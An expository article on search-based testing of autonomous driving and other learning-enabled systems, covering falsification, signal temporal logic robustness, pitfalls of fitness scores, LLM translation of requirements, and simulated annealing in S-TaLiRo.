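# Search-Based Testing of AI Systems: Simulated Annealing, Multiobjective Search, Monte Carlo Tree Search and Requirements-Driven Test Generation

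## Testing as a search for failing inputs

Search-based testing is a family of automated methods for finding failures in software and in machines that software controls. A program proposes a test, runs it, computes a score for how close the run came to breaking a requirement, and uses that score to choose the next test. This makes finding failures an optimisation problem. Researchers began applying the idea to ordinary code in the 1970s and later extended it to driving software, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and applications built on language models. Many of these newer targets are learning-enabled systems, which means that at least one component, such as a car's object detector, learned its behaviour from training data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

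### A parking car and a crossing pedestrian

Most of the vocabulary fits into one small example. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, tested an industrial automated valet parking system, which takes a car along a precalculated path to a parking spot with nobody driving. That software is the system under test. In the scenario they chose, a pedestrian walks across the car's path from the right, and the tester controls three numbers:

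- the speed of the car, from 0.3 to 3 m/s
- the speed of the pedestrian, from 0.5 to 2 m/s
- the time at which the pedestrian starts to walk, from 0 to 5 s

A test input assigns a value to each of the three variables. The search space is the set of all such inputs, here a three-dimensional box. No search will find a failure that depends on a variable the tester left out, such as rain or a second pedestrian.

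The tests run in a simulator because using a real pedestrian would be dangerous. The simulator takes a test input, runs the parking software, and returns the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian throughout the run. An oracle then determines whether the test passed. Here, the car must keep at least a set distance from people and objects whenever it moves faster than a set speed. A domain expert picks both thresholds.

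An oracle gives only a pass or a fail. A run passes whether the car stops five metres short of the pedestrian or just outside the permitted distance, so passes alone can't guide the search towards a failure. The fitness function guides it by measuring how close each run came to failing. Sorokin and colleagues compute two numbers from each run: the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, adjusted so that a pedestrian in front of the car counts as more dangerous, and the car's speed at that moment. For requirements in a formal logic, a common choice is robustness, the signed margin by which a run satisfies the requirement.

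In an invented example, the crossing point is 6 m ahead of the car, the pedestrian starts 3 m to the side of the car's path, and the car never brakes. The fitness is the distance left between the car and the crossing point when the pedestrian gets there, and a lower value means the test is closer to failure.

| Run | Car speed | Pedestrian speed | Start time | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
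| 1 | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.0 s | 4.0 m |
| 2 | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.0 s | 2.0 m |
| 3 | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 s | 2.5 m |
| 4 | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.5 s | 0.5 m |

Run 1 is a random guess. Delaying the pedestrian in run 2 halves the distance, so the search keeps the change. A faster pedestrian in run 3 increases the distance, so the search goes back to run 2 and delays the start again. It continues until the oracle reports a failure or the budget runs out, where the budget is the number of runs or the computing time that the tester allows. A real parking system brakes according to what its sensors detect, so nobody can work out the last column on paper.

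### Where the method came from

Cohen, a software-testing researcher at Iowa State University, traces the field to a 1976 paper by Webb Miller and David Spooner. As McMinn (2004) explains their method in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, the tester picked one path through a program and replaced each branch condition along it with a number measuring how far the condition was from holding. For example, the condition a = b became the absolute difference between a and b. A numerical optimiser then adjusted the program's inputs until all the conditions held. Little work followed until Bogdan Korel extended the idea in 1990, and Harman and Jones coined the broader term "search-based software engineering" in 2001. An early application to cars was *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (Bühler and Wegener, 2004), which used evolutionary search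 to test a self-parking system and found that the search converged faster when the fitness function measured an area than when it measured a distance. Harman, McMinn and colleagues, in *Search Based Software Engineering*, considered it a special strength of software that the search can work directly on the product without a simulation, but testers of driving systems give up this advantage.

### Why learned components suit a search

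Testers of conventional programs often measure their progress by code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing machine learning based systems* that this measure is almost uninformative for a trained network. The code is usually a plain sequence of library calls, and a single input executes all of it. The network's behavior depends on its trained weights, which people find very hard to interpret. A search can treat the system as a black box because it only needs to supply inputs and observe outputs.

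There are also too many possible inputs to try them all. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated drives with 32 attributes, covering the road, the vehicle, the weather and the surroundings. These attributes give more than 2³² combinations, and one simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer. At 20 minutes each, a single machine would need over 160,000 years to run them all. Exhaustive testing is even less feasible when something new can happen at every time step, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

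Formal verification can in principle give a stronger result than testing, because it can prove that no failure exists. But the proof has to account for every possible execution, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe two obstacles to this in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Researchers can prove properties of small neural networks, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for the same techniques. A requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians" also depends on what the pedestrians do, so a proof would need a mathematical model of them as well as the car. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers both formal methods and failure search by sampling.

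The drawback of search is that finding no failures does not prove that none exist. Confidence grows with further sampling, but when the runs are not random, it is hard to say how much confidence a given number of runs without a failure justifies. The Stanford AI Lab listed this among the open problems in its summary of the subject.

### One component or the closed loop

A tester can search for failures in the learned component alone or in the whole system. Component testing, also known as offline testing, feeds a network inputs from a fixed dataset and compares each output with the expected one. Closed-loop, or online, testing runs the network as part of the system in its environment. In a self-driving car, for example, the network's output moves the car, the car's new position changes the next camera image, and the next output depends on that image. The oracle checks whether the car hit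 something or left its lane. These failures are often easier to define than the correct output for every image.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often component tests and closed-loop tests agree. They ran three publicly available networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle through 90 simulated scenarios each. A network passed the component test if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The verdicts differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of these 152 cases, the network passed the component test but the car drifted too far. In the other two, the network failed the component test but passed the closed-loop test because the road was too short for the drift to cross the limit.

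This happened because small errors accumulated. In one scenario the network's error stayed under one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m off centre, as each error put the car in a slightly worse position for the next image. A fixed dataset cannot reproduce this because the network's output does not affect the next image. The networks tested were weak drivers, failing the closed-loop test in 72 to 76 of the 90 scenarios. The percentages might differ for better networks, but errors would accumulate by the same mechanism.

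Ul Haq and colleagues tried to learn rules for when fast component tests agree with simulations. Such rules could show which scenarios need a simulation, but none that they could confirm predicted agreement with a probability above 71%. Their study took about 350 hours of simulation to cover just over 700 scenarios. Such long simulation times explain the interest in surrogate models, which are fast learned predictors that replace some of the simulator runs.

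Errors in a component can also matter less to the whole system than they seem to when the component is tested alone. The steering networks controlled the wheels directly, and a large average error practically always put the car off course. Most learned components instead pass their output to other software. Riccio and colleagues treat occasional wrong predictions as unavoidable and expect a well-built system to compensate for them, so a misclassification becomes a system failure only when the rest of the system cannot do so.

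*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example from recorded traffic in which a detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. Measured by the braking needed to avoid a collision, the error scored 10 m/s², the top of the scale. A gentle lane change, with a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s², would have been enough. Two other missed objects were on the opposite road. These figures come from calculations on recorded scenes rather than closed-loop runs, so they show that a manoeuvre existed that would have avoided a collision, but not whether a given car would have made it.

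The timing and duration of an error make a large difference. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted artificial perception errors and counted the accidents that followed. When errors occurred with a probability of 50%, the odds of an accident were 8.53 times the baseline, and longer-lasting errors were more dangerous. In the parking example, a detector that loses the pedestrian for a single frame while the car is still far off has probably done no harm. Losing the same pedestrian for the last second before the paths cross could cause a collision, though a component test might score the frames identically. The *White paper* (2026) on transferring civilian research to defence software gives a similar reason for simulating whole systems, which is that some properties emerge only in the whole system and can't be seen in its components.

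### Exploration, exploitation and the random baseline

The search in the table above was a form of hill climbing, the simplest guided method. It starts from a random test input, tries its neighbours, moves to a better one, and repeats until no neighbour improves the score. It can therefore stop at a local minimum, a test input that scores better than everything near it even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

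McMinn gives a small example in ordinary code. A statement runs only if a = b, b = c and c is below zero, and the search starts with all three variables at 10. Both equalities already hold, and changing any single variable breaks at least one of them. A search that alters one variable at a time therefore gets stuck, although setting all three to −1 would reach the statement. A search of the parking system could get stuck in a similar way. If the system brakes late for slow pedestrians who set off early, and doesn't brake at all for fast ones who set off late, a search that starts with early crossings may settle on the nearest miss among them and never try the late ones.

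Every search therefore divides its budget between exploitation (running tests close to the best ones so far) and exploration (running tests in parts of the space it has hardly tried). Restarting a hill climb from a new random point is a crude way to explore. Other methods explore by sometimes accepting a worse test input, keeping many candidates at once, or rewarding candidates that differ from earlier ones. A search that exploits too much keeps refining one near miss, while one that explores too much moves on from failures it was close to finding.

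Random testing ignores the fitness function and draws each test input independently. It is the baseline that a guided method has to beat on the same budget. If a share *p* of the search space leads to failure, then *n* uniform draws contain at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a hundred runs find a failure 63% of the time, which leaves a guided method little room for improvement. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, McMinn's figure for the chance that three random whole numbers from 1 to 100 all match, a hundred runs find one about 1% of the time. At half an hour per simulation, the 10,000 runs needed on average to find a failure would take nearly seven months.

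Harman and colleagues told newcomers that a guided search with almost any reasonable settings may comfortably outperform a random one. They were writing about ordinary software engineering problems, so the claim needs testing case by case for learning-enabled systems. Random testing also has the advantage that its draws represent the whole search space, so 459 draws without a failure justify 99% confidence that less than 1% of the space fails. The raw failure count from a guided search does not support such an estimate, because the search picks inputs that look dangerous.

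### Finding one failure, the likeliest failure, or all of them

Studies of search-based testing report success at different jobs, and a method can be good at one and poor at another.

Falsification is the search for any test input that breaks the requirement. Corso and colleagues write this as finding an *x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ *ψ*, where *f*(*x*) is the run that *x* produces and *ψ* is the requirement. In the parking example, a single triple of numbers that produces a failure is enough. An engineer can replay that run and look for the fault, but one failure does not show how often such failures would happen in a real car park.

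Finding the most likely failure means assigning a probability *p*(*x*) to each test input and searching for the failing *x* with the highest probability. These probabilities have to come from experts or data, because the parking example gives only a range for each of its three variables. If we sampled uniformly from those ranges, a pedestrian hurrying at 2 m/s would be as likely as one walking at an ordinary pace. With a realistic model of how people walk, the most likely failure might be a quite different triple from the first one found by falsification. The most likely failure is still only one event, so estimating the total probability that the system fails is a separate task, for which Corso and colleagues present separate sampling methods.

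Mapping the failing region means finding test inputs throughout the part of the search space that leads to failure. Sorokin and colleagues argue for this aim because varied failures help engineers identify separate causes and the conditions behind them. Two hundred failures with almost the same speeds and start time would each falsify the system, but together they would map very little of the failing region. Success at mapping is also harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing where the failing region lies. Sorokin and colleagues approximated the region by running a grid of tests across the entire search space. This was feasible with three variables, but they say it is probably infeasible for larger systems.

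## Turning a requirement into a number to minimise

In the parking example, people built the oracle and the fitness function separately. Nothing guarantees that the two agree, so a search can keep improving its fitness without getting closer to a failure as the oracle defines it. Requirements-driven test generation avoids this problem by deriving both from a single requirement. The tester writes the requirement in a formal language, and a program uses it to compute one number for each run. The number's sign shows whether the run meets the requirement, and its size guides the search.

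In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) built such a system for simulated cars that have neural network components and perceive the road through cameras, lidar and radar. They write their requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for quantities that change over time, and the number they compute is called the robustness.

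### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The simplest STL statement is a predicate, which compares a quantity with a threshold at one moment, such as "the gap to the vehicle in front exceeds 1 m". Larger requirements combine predicates using "not", "and", "or" and "implies", along with the temporal operators always (□), eventually (◇) and until, each of which can be limited to a time interval. For example, "whenever y is −10 or less, it reaches 10 or more within 2 seconds" becomes □(y ≤ −10 → ◇[0,2](y ≥ 10)).

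The robustness of a predicate is the signed distance from the current values to the boundary of the set where the predicate holds. It is positive inside that set and negative outside. For one quantity and one threshold, this is just the margin. Fixed rules then combine the margins:

| Formula | Holds when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| x > c | x exceeds c now | x − c |
| not A | A does not hold | A's value with the sign flipped |
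| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
| always[a,b] A | A holds at every moment from a to b | A's lowest value in the interval |
| eventually[a,b] A | A holds at some moment from a to b | A's highest value in the interval |
| A until[a,b] B | B holds at some moment t from a to b, and A holds at every moment before t | for each t, the smaller of B's value at t and A's lowest value before t; then the highest of these over all t |

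"A implies B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of B's value and the negative of A's. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' values because both parts have to hold, and "always" takes the minimum over every moment because it is in effect one long "and". A positive result means the run satisfies the requirement, a negative one means the run violates it, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the result is a distance, and any other run that stays within that distance of the first one gets the same verdict.

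Suppose a car must stay more than 1 m behind the vehicle in front for five seconds. In STL, this requirement is □[0,5](gap > 1). Two invented runs, sampled once a second, differ in how hard the vehicle in front brakes.

| Braking | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 10 m | 7 m | 5 m | 4 m | 5 m | 7 m | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Hard | 10 m | 6 m | 3 m | 0.6 m | 1.5 m | 4 m | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |

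The run with hard braking fails because of a single reading, and its other five gaps don't affect the score. If the requirement used "eventually" instead of "always", both runs would score 9, from the opening gap. If the requirement also said that the car must never slow by more than 6 m/s², and the gentle run peaked at 4 m/s², that run's robustness would be 2, the smaller of its gap score of 3 and its braking score of 2. This compares metres with metres per second squared, which can cause serious trouble in a search.

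The score also depends on the exact wording of the formula. In an example from Tuncali and colleagues, a car on adaptive cruise control follows a vehicle whose acceleration and driving mode are set by the search. The formula requires the gap between them to stay above zero from time 5 onwards. In one run the vehicles collide at about time 4, but the robustness of −1.0841 comes from time 5.2446, the worst moment in the interval that the formula covers. If the simulated positions had separated again before time 5, the run would have passed despite the collision.

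### Falsification, and what a failed search leaves open

Falsification now has a precise form. The tester looks for a run σ whose robustness ρ for the requirement φ is below zero, and the usual method is to minimise the robustness over all the runs that the system can produce:

σ* = arg min ρ(φ, σ)

The search doesn't need to reach the true minimum, because any run that scores below zero is a counterexample. Runs that score just above zero are also useful because they show where the system nearly violates the requirement, and testers can give those situations extra attention later in development.

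A search that never gets below zero does not prove that the runs it did not try also stay above zero. If the lowest value it found was 0.3, the true minimum is 0.3 or lower, and may be far below zero in a part of the search space it never reached. Tuncali and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether every possible run stays above zero, so they look for violations instead.

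Waga (2020) writes in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that a failed search also gives the engineer very little information. Waga's partial remedy is to fit a finite-state model to the results of earlier runs. A model checker, a program that examines every behaviour of such a model, looks for violations, and the simulator then confirms or refutes each one. Refuted violations help to correct the model. The same model can be used for several requirements, and the engineer can still study it if no violation turns up. The method declares a requirement satisfied when it can no longer find a difference between the model and the system, but Waga notes that this verdict is not always correct. A guarantee needs further assumptions, such as a known limit on the system's number of states.

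### Five requirements for a self-driving car

Tuncali and colleagues wrote five kinds of requirement, some for the whole car, some for its sensors and one for the connection between them:

- No collision: the distance to every object always stays above a small threshold.
- Timely detection: whenever an object is visible to a sensor but undetected, then within t₁ seconds the sensor detects it or the object goes out of view. In symbols, □((visible ∧ ¬detected) → ◇[0,t₁](detected ∨ ¬visible)).
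- Bounded localisation error: whenever the sensor misses a visible object or misplaces it by more than a set limit, then within t₁ seconds the error falls below the limit or the object goes out of view.
- No sensor fault leading to a crash: the car never goes through t₁ seconds in which the sensor constantly misses or misplaces a visible object, without a collision, and then collides with that object before t₂.
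- No needless braking: the car never uses more than half of its braking force for t₁ seconds while a simple forecast of everyone's motion predicts no collision. It also never releases the brake from such braking three times in quick succession.

The fourth requirement addresses a problem with component testing, where many perception errors do no harm to the car as a whole. A run violates the requirement when a crash comes soon after a perception error. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, so someone still has to check whether the error caused the crash.

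A flickering detector that registers a pedestrian for only one frame in every period of t₁ seconds satisfies the timely-detection requirement, although a path planner could make little use of such a signal. An engineer who wants steady detection has to include it in the formula.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

"Never collide", which looks like the most natural of the five requirements, is unfair when the search controls other road users, because it makes the car responsible for everyone's behaviour. If the search steers a van in the next lane, it can drive the van into the side of the car, and the robustness drops below zero. The engineer learns nothing about the driving software, because no driver could have escaped. Tuncali and colleagues warn that a search will seek out such crashes if the other vehicles are agile enough.

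They suggest two fixes. The tester can apply the requirement only to static objects, which is simple but excludes most of the interesting traffic. Or the tester can add assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a collision, for example that the van leaves a certain gap when it changes lanes. The requirement then becomes "if the van leaves that gap, the car does not collide", and a collision counts as a violation only if the van left the gap.

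*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds avoidability into the scenario. Other researchers check after the attack whether a safe path existed, restrict the other vehicles so that some safe manoeuvre always remains, or compare the car with a reference driver to decide who was at fault. Zeng and colleagues use STL to describe both the dangerous situation and the response to it, and each clause names the vehicle it may change and the vehicles it may read. The program first plans the attacker's path against a car that does not react. It then fixes that path and looks for a response, which may begin only once the attack has started.

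Both restrictions mattered in a test where a vehicle cuts in. When the car's safety clauses could also move the attacker, they pushed it back and cancelled the attack. When the program planned the attack against a car that was already responding, the attacker followed the car's response, cut in and braked to a standstill. With both restrictions in place, the attacker cut in and the car avoided it by braking at 2.8 m/s². The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public driving data could express. Zeng and colleagues work with vehicle paths and do not simulate sensors, so a valid scenario shows that a safe path existed, but not that the car's perception would have recognised the danger in time.

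### Where the score misleads

A reasonable requirement can still produce a score that guides the search badly. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) includes a requirement designed to demonstrate this. During a 30-second drive, the car's speed must either stay below 100 up to second 29 or stay above 65 during the last second. To violate the requirement, the car has to reach 100 and then brake to 65 or less before the end.

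The robustness of "or" is the larger of the two values, so at any constant speed s it is max(100 − s, s − 65). This is 30 at speeds of 70 and 95, and reaches its minimum of 17.5 at 82.5. A search over constant speeds therefore settles at 82.5, a moderate cruising speed that is far from a violation.

The search can still get stuck when the speed is allowed to vary during the drive. If it raises the early peak to 90 and leaves the ending at 82.5, the speed-limit margin falls to 10, but the margin for the last second is still 17.5, so the score stays at 17.5. If it only slows to 75 at the end, the score also stays at 17.5. The score falls to 10 only when the search makes both changes at once. McMinn's example of three equal variables has the same problem, since changing one at a time never helped. Zhang and colleagues responded with a tree search that builds the drive one segment at a time.

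This kind of masking is a common problem because most industrial requirements have the form "whenever A happens, B must follow", which is logically equivalent to "either A does not happen, or B follows". The fair version of "never collide" has this form, as do the requirements for timely detection and bounded localisation error.

Yes-or-no predicates cause a related difficulty. One benchmark requirement in the same 2018 paper is that the speed in third gear never falls below 20. While the car is in any other gear, the search cannot tell from the score how to reach third. Uniform random sampling found a violation in all ten trials. A standard guided search using CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser, found one in only six, although those six took about 30 seconds on average, compared with 289 for random sampling. A tester can treat the gear as a number and measure its distance from 3, but a four-speed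 gearbox only moves in whole steps, so the score stays flat between gear changes. The timely-detection requirement consists entirely of yes-or-no facts, but a tester might replace "detected" with the detector's confidence, where the detector provides it.

When quantities are on different scales, one can also mask changes in another. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 60, the score is max(1000, 40) = 1000. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 30, it is max(1000, 10) = 1000, so the score does not reflect that the speed is much closer to the limit. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make this worse without changing the meaning of the requirement.

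Their experiments show how much the units can matter. A simulated car had to keep its speed below a limit in the 130s and its engine below 4,780 rpm. The researchers multiplied the speed and its limit by the same factor, which does not change which runs fail. With the original units, Breach, an established falsification tool, found a violation in 15 of 30 trials. It found one in all 30 when the speed was divided by 100, and in none when the speed was multiplied by 10. An engineer might well multiply by 10 to bring speed and rpm to similar sizes, but here that made the search worse. Replacing the minimum and maximum with other fixed operations, such as multiplication and addition, does not solve the problem either.

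Their repair keeps the two values separate. It treats the halves of the requirement as a multi-armed bandit, like two slot machines with unknown payouts, and chooses in each round which half to try to violate. The payout is the share of a half's starting robustness that the search has removed so far. A fall from 2,000 to 1,000 in the engine margin and a fall from 40 to 20 in the speed margin both give a payout of 0.5, so the units cancel out. For a requirement with "and", violating either half violates the whole requirement. For one with "or", the method scores each half only at the moments when the other is already false, so a negative score always means that the whole requirement is violated.

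On the example above, this method succeeded in 27 to 29 of 30 trials at every scale. It also did better than Breach on benchmarks in their original scales. It assumes that each half is fairly easy to break on its own, since otherwise there are hardly any moments to score. It covers requirements in which a single "always" applies to both halves, unlike the speed example, whose two halves cover different periods.

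Zeng and colleagues use a simpler repair, dividing each predicate by a nominal scale. This leaves the verdict unchanged, but someone has to choose the scales, and the results with Breach suggest that this choice can determine whether a search succeeds.

### From sentences and laws to formulas

All this requires a formula, but engineers usually start with a requirement written in natural language. Early tools translated restricted English using grammars and fixed patterns, while large language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Translation errors are especially harmful in search-based testing because the search looks for violations of the wrong rule, and the oracle confirms them using the same rule.

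The errors are easy to make. "Within half an hour the aircraft exceeds 10,000 ft at 200 knots or more" has to become ◇[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89) if the system records seconds, metres and metres per second. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to use a calculator for such conversions, and compared it with much larger commercial models. They compared the models on DeepSTL, an older set of English sentences generated from a grammar, and their own STL-Bench, in which most items need a calculation. They also had people write about 200 requirements.

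| Test | Small trained model | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL, automatic matching | 81% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| STL-Bench in English, automatic matching | 51% | 26% | 31% | 22% |
| STL-Bench in English, judged by people | 53% | 53% | 50% | – |
| Hand-written requirements | 54% | 53% | 51% | – |

The small model used no calculator on DeepSTL. Automatic matching underrated the commercial models because it rejected many formulas that had the right meaning but looked different from the reference. The score for Claude Opus 4.7 therefore doubled when people judged the formulas. Even so, almost half of the formulas for realistic requirements were wrong. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what is possible now, but they are a good reason for an engineer to read every formula before using it in a search.

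Besides working out the arithmetic, someone has to connect each phrase to a signal that the system records. For example, "the pedestrian is close" has to refer to a particular distance in the simulator's output. In *GinSign*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) observe that existing translators either assume this connection is already there or make it with low accuracy. Automatic checks can catch some mistakes. Zeng and colleagues have a language model draft each scenario, and a type checker sends it back for repair if, for instance, the car's clauses refer to the attacker before the attack begins. This kind of check can't catch a wrong threshold, such as 3 seconds where it should have been 2.

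Traffic law is an attractive source of requirements because it already sets out what drivers must do. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate rules from the German road traffic regulations and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, the language that STL extends. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) also derives requirements from traffic law and fits them to the driving scenario. Laws contain permissions and exceptions as well as duties, so some researchers prefer defeasible deontic logic, according to *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025). This logic represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and allows one rule to override another.

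### Requirements that STL does not suit

STL compares signals with thresholds that the tester fixes in advance. It cannot refer back to a value from earlier in the run, so it cannot express many properties involving oscillation or local peaks. An extension called STL\* adds an operator that stores the current value for later comparison, but this makes the robustness slow to compute. Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024), in *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)*, took about 17 minutes to compute it to within 2% for a run of 10,000 samples and a formula with two stored values. In a search that scores hundreds of runs, the scoring would take as long as many driving simulations.

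When a network takes images as input, nobody can write a condition such as "a vehicle is in the same lane" as a formula over pixels, even though it is clear to a person, because vehicles, lane markings and lighting vary too much. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) keeps such conditions in structured English. One of its requirements, drawn from Virginia's law against following too closely, is that the network must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 m ahead in its lane. The requirement applies in fewer situations than the law and demands less, so any network that breaks the requirement also breaks the law.

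For each requirement, the method fine-tunes an image generator on the training images that meet the requirement's condition. The generator produces new images of the same kind, and a simple check on the network's output, such as whether the acceleration is above zero, serves as the oracle. The method draws its images at random and uses the output only to decide pass or fail, so it has an oracle taken from the requirement but no fitness function.

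Separately trained classifiers judged that the generated images matched their conditions 91.9% of the time across 19 requirements, and 82.3% of the time for the seven driving requirements. The tests exposed failures for 17 of the 19. Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5%, but these are shares of all tests. As a share of failures, the rate can be far higher. For example, under one requirement, the network had to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 m ahead. About 11% of the tests for this requirement failed, but all 30 failing images that the researchers inspected showed a vehicle within 10 m, so the network was right not to accelerate. After they removed some misleading images from the generator's training data, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image also broke the condition.

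## Simulated annealing and covering arrays

Even with a program that computes the robustness of each run, the tester needs a rule for choosing the next test input. Simulated annealing is one such rule. Unlike hill climbing, it sometimes moves to a worse test input, so it can escape a local minimum. It accepts such moves less often as the search goes on. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets the atoms of a hot metal settle into a stable arrangement.

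Annealing suits quantities that can change by small amounts, such as speeds and distances. For choices such as car model or clothing colour, researchers have combined it with covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that cover many combinations of values.

### Accepting a worse test input

The basic algorithm has six steps:

1. Run a starting test input and compute its robustness.
2. Change the input slightly at random to get a neighbour, and run the neighbour.
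3. If the neighbour's robustness is below zero, report a failure and stop.
4. If it is no higher than the current robustness, move to the neighbour.
5. If it is higher by an amount d, move to the neighbour with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise stay at the current input.
6. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

In the parking example, run 3 increased the distance left from 2.0 m to 2.5 m, so the hill climb went back to run 2. Annealing would have accepted this 0.5 m increase with probability 61% at T = 1, but only 0.7% at T = 0.1.

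| Rise in score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 14% | 2% | practically never |

The search accepts almost any move at a high temperature and behaves like a hill climb at a low one. Whether a temperature is high depends on the units of the score. If the engineer switches from metres to centimetres, the rise of 0.5 becomes 50, and a search at T = 1 will almost never accept it.

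Annealing can also cross flat stretches, because it always accepts a neighbour with an equal score. The earlier speed requirement, which a car violates by reaching 100 and then braking to 65, has such a stretch. A hill climb that accepts only improvements rejects a higher early peak or a slower ending, because neither change lowers the score by itself. Annealing can keep one change and add the other later. It still needs some luck to make both, because the score doesn't guide the search on the flat stretch.

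### Steps, cooling and restarts

The choice of neighbour in step 2 has a large effect on the search. If the neighbour is a fresh uniform draw, the search has little advantage over random testing. A common choice is to draw from a bell curve centred on the current input. A narrow curve produces neighbours with similar scores, which the search usually accepts, but the search then needs many runs to make progress. A wide curve produces bigger jumps, and the search rejects most of them once it has found a fairly good input.

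Sampling from a bell curve can also produce inputs outside the search space, such as a pedestrian who starts walking at −0.4 seconds. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid this with a "hit-and-run" step. The program picks a random direction, works out how far it can go each way before leaving the search space, and draws a distance within that range. If one parameter is tightly limited, a random direction soon reaches that limit, so the other parameters can change only slightly. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy by Aerts and colleagues (2018), who draw a separate distance for each parameter.

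A simple cooling schedule multiplies the temperature T by a fixed factor after every run. With a factor of 0.95, T falls from 1 to about 0.1 in 45 runs. Cooling too fast turns the search into a hill climb before it has found a good region, while cooling too slowly uses up the available runs on near-random moves. A tester can also restart the search by raising the temperature again or beginning from a new input. When each simulation takes minutes, trying many schedules on the real system takes too long, so the tester has to guess a reasonable one or let the program adjust it.

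### The version in S-TaLiRo

S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox for falsification, adjusts the temperature automatically and aims for the search to accept and reject equal numbers of neighbours. It raises the temperature when the search rejects too many, which often means that the search has reached a local minimum, and lowers it when the search accepts too many. The textbook algorithm never raises the temperature, but Corso and colleagues still class this method as simulated annealing. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python toolbox for the same kind of testing, in which users can swap the optimiser or the program that computes robustness.

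Some test inputs are whole signals, such as the position of a throttle over 30 seconds. To search over them, the tester describes each signal with a few numbers. Abbas and colleagues used seven throttle values, each held for an equal share of the 30 seconds, to test a model of an automatic transmission. The requirement was that either the vehicle stay below 120 km/h throughout or the engine stay below 4,500 rpm throughout. S-TaLiRo found a violation after 41 simulations. Seven values cannot represent a throttle that oscillates several times a second, so the search would miss any failure that requires one. Corso and colleagues report that Aerts and colleagues added an outer annealing loop that chooses how finely to divide the signal, and got better results on some problems.

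S-TaLiRo also has a method for requirements that depend on a mode, such as the current gear, where the ordinary score stays flat between mode changes. It replaces the single score with two numbers. The first is the number of mode changes that separate the run from a violation, and the second breaks ties by measuring how close the run is to triggering the next change. On one such requirement for the transmission, a search using only the first number found a violation in 94 of 100 attempts, compared with 55 for random testing. The tie-breaker did not help in the one benchmark where Abbas and colleagues could try it. On a hard requirement in that benchmark, the search succeeded 38 times with the tie-breaker and 47 times without it, compared with 5 for random testing.

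For requirements without modes, they compared the search with random testing on the transmission and on an electronic circuit called a delta-sigma modulator. Each method had 100 attempts of up to 1,000 simulations, and the table shows how many attempts found a violation.

| System and requirement | S-TaLiRo | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, easy requirement | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, hard requirement | 51 | 0 |
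| Modulator, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

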